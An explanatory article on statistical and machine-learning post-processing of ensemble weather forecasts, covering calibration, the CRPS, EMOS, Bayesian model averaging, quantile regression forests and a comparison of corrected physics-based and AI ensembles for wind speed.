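# Learned post-processing of ensemble weather forecasts

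## Why an ensemble needs a second step

An ensemble weather forecast is a set of forecasts, called members, that each describe a possible course of the weather over the same period. Weather centres run ensembles several times a day and use the differences among members to measure how uncertain the forecast is. If 30 of 50 members show more than a centimetre of rain tomorrow, the simplest interpretation is a 60% chance of that much rain.

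The share of ensemble members that predict an event is often a poor estimate of its probability. When 30 of 50 members predict rain, it may rain on only half of such days, or on three quarters of them. Raw ensembles tend to be biased, too cold in one place and too wet in another, and the spread of their members is usually too small, and occasionally too large, to match the actual forecast errors. Post-processing corrects these problems with a second model, fitted to past forecasts and the observations that followed them, which turns the ensemble into a forecast whose probabilities match how often events occur. Increasingly, this second model is a neural network. A post-processing model that takes in all the members and returns one forecast is called an aggregator.

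### Two ways to make an ensemble

Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere, so every weather forecast starts from a slightly wrong estimate of its current state, and the non-linear physics of weather amplifies the error. The forecast model adds errors of its own. To account for both, forecasting centres traditionally produce an ensemble by running a physics-based model from many slightly different starting states and adding random perturbations to the model as it runs. A physics-based model steps the equations of the atmosphere forward in time.

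The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) varies the starting states of its ensemble in two ways (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*). It estimates the current atmosphere several times in parallel, and it adds "singular vectors", which are perturbations that target the fastest-growing errors (Cheon, 2026, *Sonny-ENS*). Each ensemble member is then treated as one random draw from the distribution of possible weather. Every member is a full simulation that takes a lot of computing, so forecasting centres can run only 10 to 50 members per cycle (Li, Carver and colleagues, 2023, *SEEDS*).

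The alternative is to train a neural network on decades of past weather and sample from it. The training data are mostly reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. Early networks learned to minimise the mean squared error, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean of all the possible futures. Their maps therefore grow blurrier with lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. They also always produce the same forecast from the same input. To produce different ensemble members from that input, a network needs a source of randomness, and three well-known systems add it in different places.

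GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. To make one forecast step, it starts with a global field of noise and refines it repeatedly, guided by the two latest states of the atmosphere, until the noise becomes a plausible change in the weather over the next 12 hours (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GenCast*, 2023). It adds this change to the current state to get the next state, which it uses as input for the following step. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast on a grid of about 30 km, and repeating the process with fresh noise produces another ensemble member. Each member takes about 8 minutes on one of Google's AI chips. According to Cheon, GenCast outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

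FGN, also from DeepMind, needs only one pass through the network for each forecast step. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) feed 32 random numbers into layers throughout the network, where they act like a small change to its parameters. The same 32 numbers apply over the whole globe, so the step's 87 million or so output values can vary in only 32 independent ways. This probably explains why neighbouring places vary together realistically. The random numbers represent the unpredictability of the weather. To account for uncertainty about the network itself, Alet and colleagues trained four networks separately and took an equal share of the ensemble members from each.

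ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS also takes in noise through its internal layers, but it uses separate random numbers for every point of its internal grid. During training, the network produces a small group of forecasts from one starting state, and a score compares the whole group with what happened, so the network learns to turn the noise into a useful spread. ECMWF put the system into operation on 1 July 2025 as AIFS ENS, with 51 members and a 31 km grid; the physics ensemble running beside it has a 9 km grid (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS ENS still depends on the physics-based system for its starting states.

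ECMWF's first experimental AI ensemble, which Lang and Chantry (2024) presented in *Enter the ensembles*, was a diffusion model. ECMWF switched to a newer design partly for speed. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the newer design needs one model evaluation per step, while diffusion needs many, and that it was also more accurate in tests. The current version, *AIFS ENS v2*, replaced the original AIFS ENS on 12 May 2026 and has a different training loss.

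### What "one forecast" can mean

Reducing fifty scenarios to one forecast can mean four different things, and a method that does one well may be useless for another.

The simplest product is a single value, such as a maximum of 12 °C tomorrow, usually the mean or median of the members. That is enough for a weather app, or for anyone who would do the same thing whether the uncertainty was one degree or five. But averaging wind components can understate the wind speed. If two members have winds of 10 m/s, one from the west and one from the east, averaging their components gives zero wind, although their average speed is 10 m/s. Price and colleagues found a large error of this kind in GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind network whose output resembles an ensemble mean and whose wind speeds were much too low.

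A yes-or-no decision needs the probability of an event. Suppose preparing costs C and being caught unprepared costs L. Over many occasions, the cheapest policy is to prepare whenever the probability exceeds C/L. Price and colleagues give the example of a heatwave for which relief supplies cost a twentieth of the harm they would prevent, so the authorities should act at any probability above 5%. This rule works only if events forecast at 5% happen about 5% of the time. If the system forecasts 3% on days when the true chance is 8%, the authorities won't send the supplies on those days, even though they should.

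A full distribution for the wind speed at one turbine at noon on Thursday gives the probability that the wind speed will exceed any given threshold. This suits a forecast with many users, because a grid operator can use it to find the chance of too little wind and a crane operator can use it to find the chance of too much.

Some users need a corrected ensemble, meaning a set of complete scenarios with corrected bias and spread. Li and colleagues mention ship routing and energy forecasting, where it matters how the weather at different places and in different variables is related. For example, two valleys that feed one river might each have a 50% chance of heavy rain. The chance that the river receives heavy rain from both is 50% if the same storms hit both valleys, but 25% if the storms are independent. Separate distributions for each valley, even perfect ones, can't be used to tell these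 cases apart.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated, or reliable, when its probabilities match how often the events happen. When the forecast probability is 30%, the event should happen 30% of the time. A full forecast distribution is calibrated when the observation behaves like a random draw from it. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distribution is. It depends only on the forecast, so anyone can measure it before the weather occurs. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the definitions of both terms that the field now uses.

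The standard check on an ensemble is the rank histogram, which counts how often the observation falls in each position among the members, sorted from lowest to highest. With M members there are M + 1 positions, including the two outside the range. If the observation is statistically indistinguishable from a member, every position is equally likely, and the histogram should be flat over many forecasts. A U shape usually means that the ensemble is underdispersed, with too little spread for its errors, so the observation falls outside the range too often. A hump in the middle means that the ensemble is overdispersed, with too much spread. A slope from one side to the other points to a bias.

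For a continuous distribution, the equivalent is the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast distribution function F evaluated at the observation y. If the forecast gives a 20% chance to temperatures of 10 °C or lower, and the thermometer shows 10 °C, the PIT value is 0.2. Calibrated forecasts produce PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A PIT value below 0.2 means that the observation fell in the lowest 20% of the forecast distribution, which happens 20% of the time if the forecast is right. The same holds for any other value.

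Coverage and the spread-error ratio are also common measures. Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a stated prediction interval, so a 90% interval should have 90% coverage. The full range of an M-member ensemble contains M − 1 of the M + 1 slots, so its coverage should be 96% for 50 members but only 67% for five. The spread-error ratio is the ensemble's standard deviation divided by the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. It should be close to 1 on average, and lower values indicate underdispersion.

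Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Gneiting and colleagues showed why with a simulation. Each day they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, to represent everything knowable about the current state of the atmosphere. They then drew the observation from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. After 10,000 days, both had flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of the observations, respectively. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's were 4.65.

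The climatological forecast is calibrated, but it is the same every day, so it gives a farmer deciding whether to cover the crops tonight no more information than an almanac would. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes the whole difference between this forecast and the other calibrated one to information, since only the other one uses the current weather.

Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Post-processing researchers have widely adopted this rule, for instance in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021). Calibration has to come first because a forecast of exactly 12 °C with no uncertainty is perfectly sharp but almost always wrong.

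The same simulation included a forecaster, adapted from an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who picks one of three faulty distributions at random each day. One is centred half a unit too high, another is half a unit too low, and the third has the right centre but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. Every forecast is wrong, but the faults nearly cancel over time, so the PIT histogram looks flat. A flat histogram is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good forecast. A post-processing method can be well calibrated over the year yet too confident every winter, so it helps to check seasons, places and weather types separately.

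### Putting a number on it

Histograms are awkward for comparing methods, and a network cannot train on one directly, so both tasks need a score. The average distance between the members and the observation is a poor choice, because a forecaster judged on it would do best to place every member at the median of what they expect, leaving no spread to show what they know about the uncertainty.

A proper scoring rule closes this loophole. It is a penalty whose average is lowest when the forecaster issues the distribution G that the observations come from. Another distribution F may have the same expected penalty as G, but if the rule is strictly proper, only G reaches the minimum, so the forecaster has no reason to report anything except an honest judgement. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) sets out the general theory.

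In weather forecasting the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value of z or less, and 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if the observation y is z or less and 0 otherwise. For every threshold z, the formula squares the difference between the forecast probability and this 0 or 1, then adds up the results. A lower score is better, and the score has the same units as the forecast, such as degrees for temperature. For a single-value forecast, the score equals the absolute error.

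An ensemble with members x₁ to x_M has a step-shaped distribution function, and the integral becomes

CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

The first term is the average distance from the members to the observation, the same number that made a bad score on its own. The second term is half the average distance between pairs of members. Subtracting it gives credit for spread, in just the amount that makes the whole score proper. (A variant called the fair CRPS divides by M(M − 1) in place of M², to correct for small ensembles.)

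Suppose a five-member ensemble forecasts 11, 11.5, 12, 12.5 and 13 °C, and the observed temperature is 10 °C. The members' distances from the observation are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 °C, with an average of 2.0 °C. The distances between members, counting each pair in both directions, total 20 °C, which is divided by 2 × 25 to give 0.4 °C. The CRPS is therefore 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 °C. The integral gives the same result. The interval from 10 to 11 °C, where the forecast cumulative probability was 0 and should have been 1, contributes 1.0 °C, and the four half-degree intervals above it contribute 0.32, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02 °C.

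Shifting all five members down by two degrees, so that they centre on 10 °C, lowers the score to 0.2. Keeping the centre at 12 °C and doubling the spacing, to 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 °C, leaves the average distance to the observation at 2.0 but raises the credit for spread to 0.8, so the score falls to 1.2. The wider ensemble is a better forecast for this observation, but if the thermometer had shown 12 °C, it would have scored 0.4 and the narrow one 0.2. Whether widening improves the score on average depends on how often the forecast misses by this much, which cannot be judged from a single day.

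The CRPS also distinguishes between the forecasters in the simulation, which the PIT histograms could not do. Gneiting and colleagues report an average CRPS of 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for the one whose faults cancel, and 0.78 for climatology.

### Where the errors come from, and why more members do not remove them

Some of the error is model bias. Lang and Magnusson list several examples in the first operational version of AIFS ENS. Beyond day seven, its temperatures near the ground could turn unrealistically cold at high altitudes and around the Red Sea. In dry regions it produced false traces of rain, typically less than 0.1 mm in six hours. Version 2 has built-in physical limits that reduce this false drizzle, as Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. But fixing a bias in the model itself means waiting for the next version, and the fix seldom removes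 the bias completely.

Other errors would remain even in a flawless model, because a grid cell covers a much larger area than a weather station measures. A model with a 30 km grid uses one ground height for a cell that may contain both a valley and a ridge. Air cools by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so a station 300 metres above the model's ground will be about 2 °C colder than the forecast on a typical day, which is the error in the five-member example. Rain is harder to correct. When Storm Hans struck the southern Alps in April 2025, gauges recorded up to 446 mm in 24 hours. Lang and Magnusson found that both of ECMWF's ensembles predicted the overall pattern correctly but underestimated the peaks. The AI ensemble underestimated them more, and they name its coarser grid as a likely reason.

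An ensemble can also leave out some sources of uncertainty. Price and colleagues built a comparison ensemble by perturbing only the starting state of GraphCast, a deterministic network, and it was consistently overconfident, with U-shaped rank histograms. Forecasts for stations can miss further uncertainty, because gusts and showers vary within a grid cell and members that describe only the cell average do not contain that variation. Spread can also be too large, as it was in AIFS ENS for a range of upper-air variables. Lang and Magnusson think this is probably because AIFS ENS starts from perturbations designed for the physics ensemble, whose errors are larger.

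A good result on a grid therefore does not carry over to thermometer readings. Cheon's Sonny-ENS is a small AI ensemble built from three networks of 68.9 million parameters each. Its average spread-error ratio is 0.99, close to the ideal of 1, but this was measured against reanalysis on a 1.5° grid, with cells up to 170 km across. Price and colleagues caution that the usual practice of treating one gridded estimate of the weather as the truth favours ensembles with too little spread at short lead times, because the test ignores the estimate's own errors.

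AI ensembles take little compute, so they can be run with thousands of members. Extra members reduce sampling noise, but if the ensemble is uncalibrated, they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution. Li and colleagues point out that, with a calibrated ensemble, estimating a 1% probability to within a relative error of 10% takes about 10,000 members. With 50 members, the typical error would be larger than the probability itself.

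A little algebra makes the point. Suppose that the observation has mean μ and variance σ², and that the M members are independent draws with mean μ + b, where b is the bias, and variance s². The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

b² + σ² + s²/M

Only the last term depends on the number of members. With a bias of 2 °C and both variances equal to 1, the expected squared error is 5.2 for five members, 5.02 for fifty and 5.0002 for five thousand. Without the bias, it is 1.2 for five members. The bias also lowers the spread-error ratio. With very many members, the spread is 1 °C and the typical error is 2.2 °C, so the ratio stays near 0.45 however large the ensemble becomes. Li and colleagues therefore treat the two problems as separate tasks. One of their generators makes more members like those of the US physics ensemble, and another has additional training on reanalysis to bring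 the new members closer to the weather that occurred. Estimating b requires a record of past forecasts and the station's corresponding measurements, because it cannot be determined from members of the same model alone, however many there are.

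## The classical statistical methods

Long before neural networks, statisticians developed several ways to correct a forecast's systematic errors at each station. The simplest use only a few coefficients.

### Regression on a single forecast

Statistical correction is older than ensembles. In 1972 the American meteorologists Glahn and Lowry described model output statistics (MOS), which relates a measured quantity to the variables in a single run of a weather model. The US weather service still produces MOS forecasts, and according to NOAA's *What is MOS?* it uses multiple linear regression:

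y = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ + ε

Here y might be tomorrow's measured temperature at one station. The predictors x₁ to xₚ can be model forecasts of temperature or humidity, recent observations, or facts about the location and climate. The last term, ε, is the remaining error. Least squares finds the coefficients that minimize the squared error over past cases. The US service selects predictors by forward selection, which adds one at a time, each time taking the one that improves the fit most.

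Because the regression uses local measurements, it can correct local errors even when their cause is unknown. If a station is usually 2 °C colder than the forecast, the constant a corrects for the difference. MOS can also forecast quantities that the weather model does not produce. University of Maryland class notes give visibility and the probability of thunderstorms as examples.

Regression also allows for the loss of skill with lead time. With one predictor, the fitted slope equals the correlation between forecast and observation, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. When the correlation is close to zero, as it may be two weeks ahead, so is the slope, and the corrected forecast stays near the station's average. The main drawback is that regression needs a long record of forecasts from the same weather model. When the model changes, the old coefficients may no longer fit.

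MOS can also give a probability forecast. The simplest way is to centre a normal distribution on the regression's forecast and set its variance to the mean squared error in the training data. But the distribution is then equally wide every day, both in settled weather and when a storm is approaching on an uncertain track.

### Ensemble model output statistics

An ensemble can show which days are more uncertain. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, added this information to the regression. Their method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), takes the ensemble and returns a normal distribution. When the members are interchangeable, it needs only their mean x̄ and variance s²:

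y ~ N(a₀ + a₁x̄, b₀ + b₁s²)

The first two coefficients correct the bias, as in MOS. The other two set the variance. The coefficient b₀ represents uncertainty that remains even when all the members give the same forecast, such as variation within a grid cell, and b₁ controls how much the forecast widens as the ensemble spread grows. If the spread has no relation to the error, the fitted b₁ is close to zero and the width is nearly constant again. This happened in one 40-day training period of the original study, when the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error was only 0.11.

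To fit the coefficients, Gneiting and colleagues minimised the average CRPS over the training data. For a normal distribution the integral in the CRPS has an exact solution, which makes this fast:

CRPS = σ { z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π }, with z = (y − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast, and Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. A computer starts from a guess for the four coefficients and adjusts them until the average score stops falling. This search may not find the best values, so the starting guess can matter.

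The older alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients that make the past observations most probable. Its penalty grows with the square of a large error, while the CRPS grows in proportion to the error, so a few large errors can make the distributions fitted by maximum likelihood too wide. For temperature, intervals that should have covered 66.7% of the observations covered 72.7% after maximum likelihood and 68.6% after fitting by CRPS. The CRPS intervals were also narrower, 5.4 °C compared with 5.9 °C.

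The five-member ensemble from earlier, with forecasts of 11, 11.5, 12, 12.5 and 13 °C, has a mean of 12 °C and a variance of 0.625 (dividing by M − 1, as is usual for a sample). Suppose the fit to past data gave a₀ = −0.5, a₁ = 1, b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 2. The corrected mean is then −0.5 + 12 = 11.5 °C. The corrected variance is 1 + 2 × 0.625 = 2.25, so the standard deviation is 1.5 °C.

No member was below 10 °C, so the raw ensemble gave temperatures below 10 °C a probability of zero. In the corrected forecast, 10 °C is one standard deviation below the mean, and the probability of a lower temperature is about 16%. If the observed temperature is 10 °C, z is −1 and the CRPS is 1.5 × (0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564), or about 0.90, compared with 1.6 for the raw ensemble. Shifting the members down by half a degree without widening their spread would have given 1.1, so most of the improvement in this case comes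 from the bias correction.

A single case cannot establish whether a forecast is calibrated. If the observation had been 12 °C, the corrected forecast would have scored about 0.42, worse than the raw ensemble's 0.2. Only a test on many days outside the fitting data can show whether the coefficients lower the average score and whether events given a 16% chance happen 16% of the time.

Gneiting and colleagues ran such a test on the University of Washington's five-member ensemble, using 48-hour temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000. They fitted the coefficients to the 40 most recent days available and tested the forecasts on 39 days. The range of the five raw members should have contained 66.7% of observed temperatures but contained only 28.7%. The EMOS interval designed to contain 66.7% contained 68.6%, and the average CRPS fell from 2.07 to 1.61. Correcting only the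 bias of each member left coverage at 31.1% and the CRPS at 1.89.

For sea-level pressure, bias correction alone worsened coverage from 53.9% to 40.7% because it pulled the members closer together. EMOS raised coverage to 65.9%, even though its interval was narrower than the range of the raw ensemble in 28% of the pressure forecasts.

The Washington members started from the analyses of different weather centres, so they were not interchangeable, and Gneiting and colleagues gave each one its own coefficient in the mean. Using only the ensemble mean made the scores up to 7% worse. But when two members are nearly identical, a member's coefficient can become negative, so that a higher forecast from that member lowers the corrected forecast. Forcing the coefficients to be zero or positive prevented this and left the scores almost unchanged.

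EMOS has few coefficients, so it can work with a short training record. When ECMWF tested several calibration methods on its forecasts for individual stations, EMOS gave the best results for each weather variable. Its weakness is that it reduces the members to a mean and a variance and then assumes a shape for the distribution. If half of the members predict 5 °C and half predict 15 °C, perhaps because a front arrives earlier in some than in others, a normal distribution peaks at 10 °C, which no member predicts. EMOS also treats each place and time separately, so its distributions do not show how the weather at two places varies together.

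### A distribution for each kind of weather

EMOS users also have to choose a family of distributions. The normal distribution suits temperature and sea-level pressure because their forecast errors are roughly symmetric. It suits wind speed less well because wind speed cannot be negative and its distribution has a long upper tail.

A common choice for wind speed is the truncated normal distribution, which removes the part of a normal curve below zero and scales up the rest to a total probability of 1. Another is the log-normal distribution, which has a heavier upper tail. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Lerch, 2017) summarises earlier results in which the truncated normal fitted most wind speeds better, but the log-normal was better for high ones. Forecasters can switch to the log-normal when the ensemble median exceeds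 a threshold, or fit a weighted mixture of both distributions. The mixture improved calibration significantly, but it takes much more computing to fit because its CRPS has no exact formula.

The wrong distribution family can leave errors that no choice of coefficients will remove. Taillardat, Mestre and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts Using Quantile Regression Forests and Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, tried four families for wind speed at 87 French stations. The best was a truncated normal fitted to the square root of the speed, but too many observations still fell in the lowest position of the rank histogram. Taillardat and colleagues suspect that this family does not suit light winds.

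Rain needs a different approach because many days have exactly none. A truncated normal gives zero probability to exactly 0 mm, so it can never forecast a dry day. The usual solution is censoring, which starts with a distribution that extends below zero and counts the probability below zero as the chance of no rain. For example, a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 has 31% of its probability below zero. Censoring turns this into a 31% chance of a dry day, while truncation would discard it and scale up the rest.

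Forecasters censor skewed distributions because rainfall has a long upper tail. One option is a gamma distribution shifted to the left. Scheuerer's *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013) uses the generalised extreme value distribution, which has an extra parameter for the weight of the tail. The distribution's mean depends on the ensemble's forecasts and the share of members that forecast no rain, and its scale depends on the average difference between members. Scheuerer derived an exact formula for the CRPS because fitting to a large training set could take too much computing without one.

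### Bayesian model averaging

Another way to avoid imposing a single peak is to give each member its own distribution and average them. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, adapted this from a standard method for combining statistical models. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) takes the individual members and returns the density

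p(y) = w₁g₁(y) + … + w_M g_M(y)

For temperature, gₖ is a normal distribution. Its mean, aₖ + bₖxₖ, is member k's bias-corrected forecast, and its standard deviation, σ, is the same for all members. The weight wₖ is the estimated probability that member k is the best forecast, and the weights add up to 1.

The fitting starts with a separate regression for each member, which gives aₖ and bₖ. The weights and σ would be easy to estimate if the best member in each past case were known. Because it is not, Raftery and colleagues used the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It first uses the current weights and σ to estimate the probability that each member was the best in each past case. It then sets each member's weight to the average of its probabilities and re-estimates σ from the errors, weighting each error by the probability that its member was best. The two steps repeat until the values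 settle. A final search adjusts σ to minimise the CRPS.

Two-day temperature forecasts for Packwood, Washington, on 14 June 2000 show where BMA differs from EMOS. Two members predicted about 11 °C and three about 17 to 19 °C. The BMA density had two peaks, with a total weight of 0.46 on the colder members and 0.54 on the warmer ones. The observed temperature was 19.4 °C, higher than any member had predicted but inside the 90% BMA interval.

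A member's weight depends on both its accuracy and how much information it adds to the other members. In that forecast, one member had the third-smallest error of the five over the training period but a weight of only 0.03, because its forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a slightly better member.

When the members lie close together, BMA and EMOS give almost the same answer. If BMA lowers each of the five example members by 0.5 °C, weights them equally and uses σ² = 1.75, the overall mean and variance are the same as under EMOS, and the chance of a temperature below 10 °C is again 16%. On the Washington ensemble, the two methods performed about equally well over the whole test period, with an average CRPS for temperature of 1.62 for BMA and 1.61 for EMOS. BMA's 66.7% and 90% intervals covered 66.9% and 90.0% of the observations.

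BMA also helps explain how an ensemble can have too little spread and still give useful information about uncertainty. The variance of the mixture is the variance between the corrected members plus σ². The raw ensemble contains only the first term, which can be larger on days with larger errors and still be too small every day.

The same sum is a weakness when the raw spread is already sufficient, because σ² can only add to that spread. BMA can bring the members closer together only through coefficients bₖ below 1. Raftery and colleagues simulated an ensemble that was already calibrated, and the 66.7% BMA intervals covered 71.7% of the observations. For an ensemble with four times the correct variance, they covered 72.0%, still much better than the raw range, which covered 91.3%. Like EMOS, BMA also needs a suitable distribution family for wind and rain.

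### Quantile regression and forests

Quantile regression avoids choosing a family. It estimates separate points of the distribution, such as the temperature that the observation has a 90% chance of staying below. The inputs can be any summaries of the ensemble. For a quantile at level τ, the fit minimises the pinball loss between the observation y and the forecast quantile q:

loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

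At the 90% level, the pinball loss is 0.9 for each degree by which the observation exceeds the predicted quantile and 0.1 for each degree by which it falls short. Raising the quantile slightly therefore reduces the average loss if more than 10% of observations lie above it and increases the loss if fewer do, so the loss is lowest when exactly 10% lie above. Repeating the fit at many levels gives a full distribution, and the average pinball loss over all levels is half the CRPS.

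When quantile regression fits each level separately, the forecast 80% quantile can come out higher than the 90% quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. Fitting all the levels together, with constraints that keep them in order, prevents this. Quantile regression also needs more training data than EMOS, because each level has its own set of coefficients. The data are thinnest for the highest and lowest quantiles, since few observations fall beyond them.

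Quantile regression forests, which Taillardat and colleagues applied to ensembles, can use many more inputs and do not assume that their effects are linear. A forest consists of decision trees. To build a tree, an algorithm splits past forecasts into two groups by whether one predictor exceeds a threshold, such as an ensemble median of 8 °C. It chooses the predictor and threshold that make the observations within each group as similar as possible, and keeps splitting the groups in this way until they are small. To make the trees differ, the algorithm builds each one from a different random sample of past cases and considers only a random subset of the predictors at each split.

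A new forecast follows the splits to one final group in each tree. An ordinary forest averages the observations in those groups into a single value. A quantile regression forest keeps the whole distribution of observations in each group and averages the distributions over the trees. In effect, it finds past days with similar forecasts and uses what happened on them. The predicted distribution can have two peaks, a long tail or any other shape that the past observations support.

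Taillardat and colleagues compared forests with EMOS on the 35-member ensemble of Météo-France, the French weather service. They had four years of data and scored the forecasts for 2013 and 2014, leaving out each month in turn when training the forests. One version of the forest used only statistics of the variable to be corrected, together with the month. The other had more than 40 predictors, including snowfall and radiation. Their average CRPS values at two airports were:

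| Forecast | Raw ensemble | EMOS | Forest, same variable | Forest, many variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Lyon, 36 hours (°C) | 1.221 | 0.804 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Temperature, Paris-Orly, 36 hours (°C) | 0.851 | 0.694 | 0.703 | 0.671 |
| Wind speed, Lyon, 24 hours (m/s) | 0.858 | 0.765 | 0.759 | 0.735 |
| Wind speed, Paris-Orly, 24 hours (m/s) | 0.739 | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.613 |

EMOS lowered the raw score by 11 to 34%, and the larger forest improved on EMOS by another 2 to 4%. For temperature, most of the forest's gain came from the extra predictors, since the forest without them scored about the same as EMOS across all 87 stations. For wind speed, the forest without the extra predictors did better than EMOS, probably because a suitable distribution family is harder to find.

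On a clear night with snow on the ground near Melun, south-east of Paris, the larger forest gave more weight to very low temperatures than the other methods did. Snow and clear skies let the ground cool quickly, and the forest's predictors included snowfall and radiation, while EMOS had only temperature forecasts. The forests made almost no use of the ensemble's standard deviation, but they could still draw on its spread through its 10% and 90% quantiles, which were also predictors.

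Météo-France has since adopted forests in its operational post-processing (Taillardat and Mestre, 2020). But a forest needs a large training set and cannot forecast a value above the highest observation in it. If the strongest wind in a station's training set is 25 m/s, the forest will always give 26 m/s a probability of zero.

### Correcting the members themselves

All the methods so far replace the ensemble with a distribution. Linear member-by-member correction, which Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem (2014), in *Ensemble post-processing using member-by-member approaches*, analysed, returns a corrected ensemble instead. Oghbaei and Arsenault (2026), in *A Novel Member-By-Member Postprocessing Framework for Ensemble Temperature Forecasts*, give the formula for the new value of member m as

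x′ₘ = α + βx̄ + (γ₁ + γ₂/s)(xₘ − x̄)

Here s is a measure of the ensemble's spread. The first part, α + βx̄, moves the centre of the ensemble, as a₀ and a₁ do in EMOS. The second part multiplies each member's distance from the mean by a common factor. The new spread is γ₁s + γ₂, so γ₁ scales the old spread and γ₂ adds a constant. The four coefficients are usually those that give the corrected members the lowest average CRPS. The best factor also depends on the number of members, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026) derives.

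The method would give the five example members the same mean and standard deviation as the EMOS forecast by lowering their mean by 0.5 °C and multiplying their distances from the mean by 1.9. The members would become 9.6, 10.6, 11.5, 12.4 and 13.4 °C. With an observation of 10 °C, their CRPS is 0.90, the same as for EMOS.

The advantage is that each member remains a weather scenario after correction. The coldest member at one station is still the coldest there, and a member that was cold at two neighbouring stations usually stays cold at both. The ensemble therefore keeps much of its information about how the weather is related across places and times.

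According to ECMWF, the Belgian weather service chose this method to correct ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of wind gusts and of minimum and maximum temperature. The Belgian service's forecasters already knew that the temperature forecasts were biased near the coast and in the hilly forests of the south.

The method is limited because it can only shift and stretch the ensemble. Two clusters of members remain two clusters, even if one of them has usually been wrong in the past. If all the members are identical, stretching cannot add any spread. For wind and rain, stretching can also push the lowest members below zero.

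### A test on physics and AI ensembles

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) tests how much these corrections matter for current ensembles. It compares forecasts of 10-metre wind speed from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the IFS, and its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS (AIFS). The forecasts cover 9,246 weather stations around the world from 1 July to 30 November 2025, with 50 members from each system and lead times of 1 to 15 days. For each station, the study uses the forecast at the nearest grid point.

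They corrected both ensembles with EMOS and with quantile regression, refitting each method daily on the preceding 60 days. EMOS used a truncated normal distribution, with separate coefficients for each station and lead time. Quantile regression needed more data, so they sorted the stations into 100 groups with similar winds and forecast errors and fitted one model per group. The regression took the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the ensemble as inputs and forecast 50 quantiles of the wind speed. The first training period used up the summer data, which left 79 days for testing, from 13 September to 30 November.

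Both raw ensembles had a worse average CRPS than a climatological forecast made from the last 50 wind measurements at each station. Their rank histograms were strongly U-shaped, so their spread was much too small, and they were also biased. After correction, both systems beat climatology significantly up to day 11, so the raw ensembles did contain useful information about the coming weather.

The raw IFS was better than the raw AIFS at every lead time, but correction removed much of its lead. The table compares each AIFS forecast with the IFS forecast that had the same treatment:

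| Treatment | AIFS average CRPS, day 1 | AIFS average CRPS, day 10 | Stations with a significant difference, day 1 | Stations with a significant difference, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% worse | 3.7% worse | 64.1% | 52.6% |
| EMOS | 2.7% worse | 0.1% better | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| Quantile regression | 2.8% worse | 0.01% better | 26.2% | 19.2% |

After EMOS, the IFS had a significant overall lead only on days 1 to 4 and on day 15. Among the stations with a significant difference, the IFS was better at 71% on day 1 and 50.4% on day 10. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because Kocsis and Baran tested each station for a lead in each direction at the 5% level, which would flag about 10% of stations even if the two systems were equally good.

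Coverage followed the same pattern. The intervals should have contained 96.08% of the observations, the share expected to fall within the range of a calibrated 50-member ensemble. Raw coverage was too low, but it rose with lead time as the members spread out, and it was always higher for the IFS than for the AIFS. Correction raised coverage for both systems and left no visible difference between them. Some bias and underdispersion remained, and corrected coverage fell slightly with lead time. Beyond day 10, the raw IFS intervals were on average wider than the climatological ones but still less well calibrated than the corrected forecasts.

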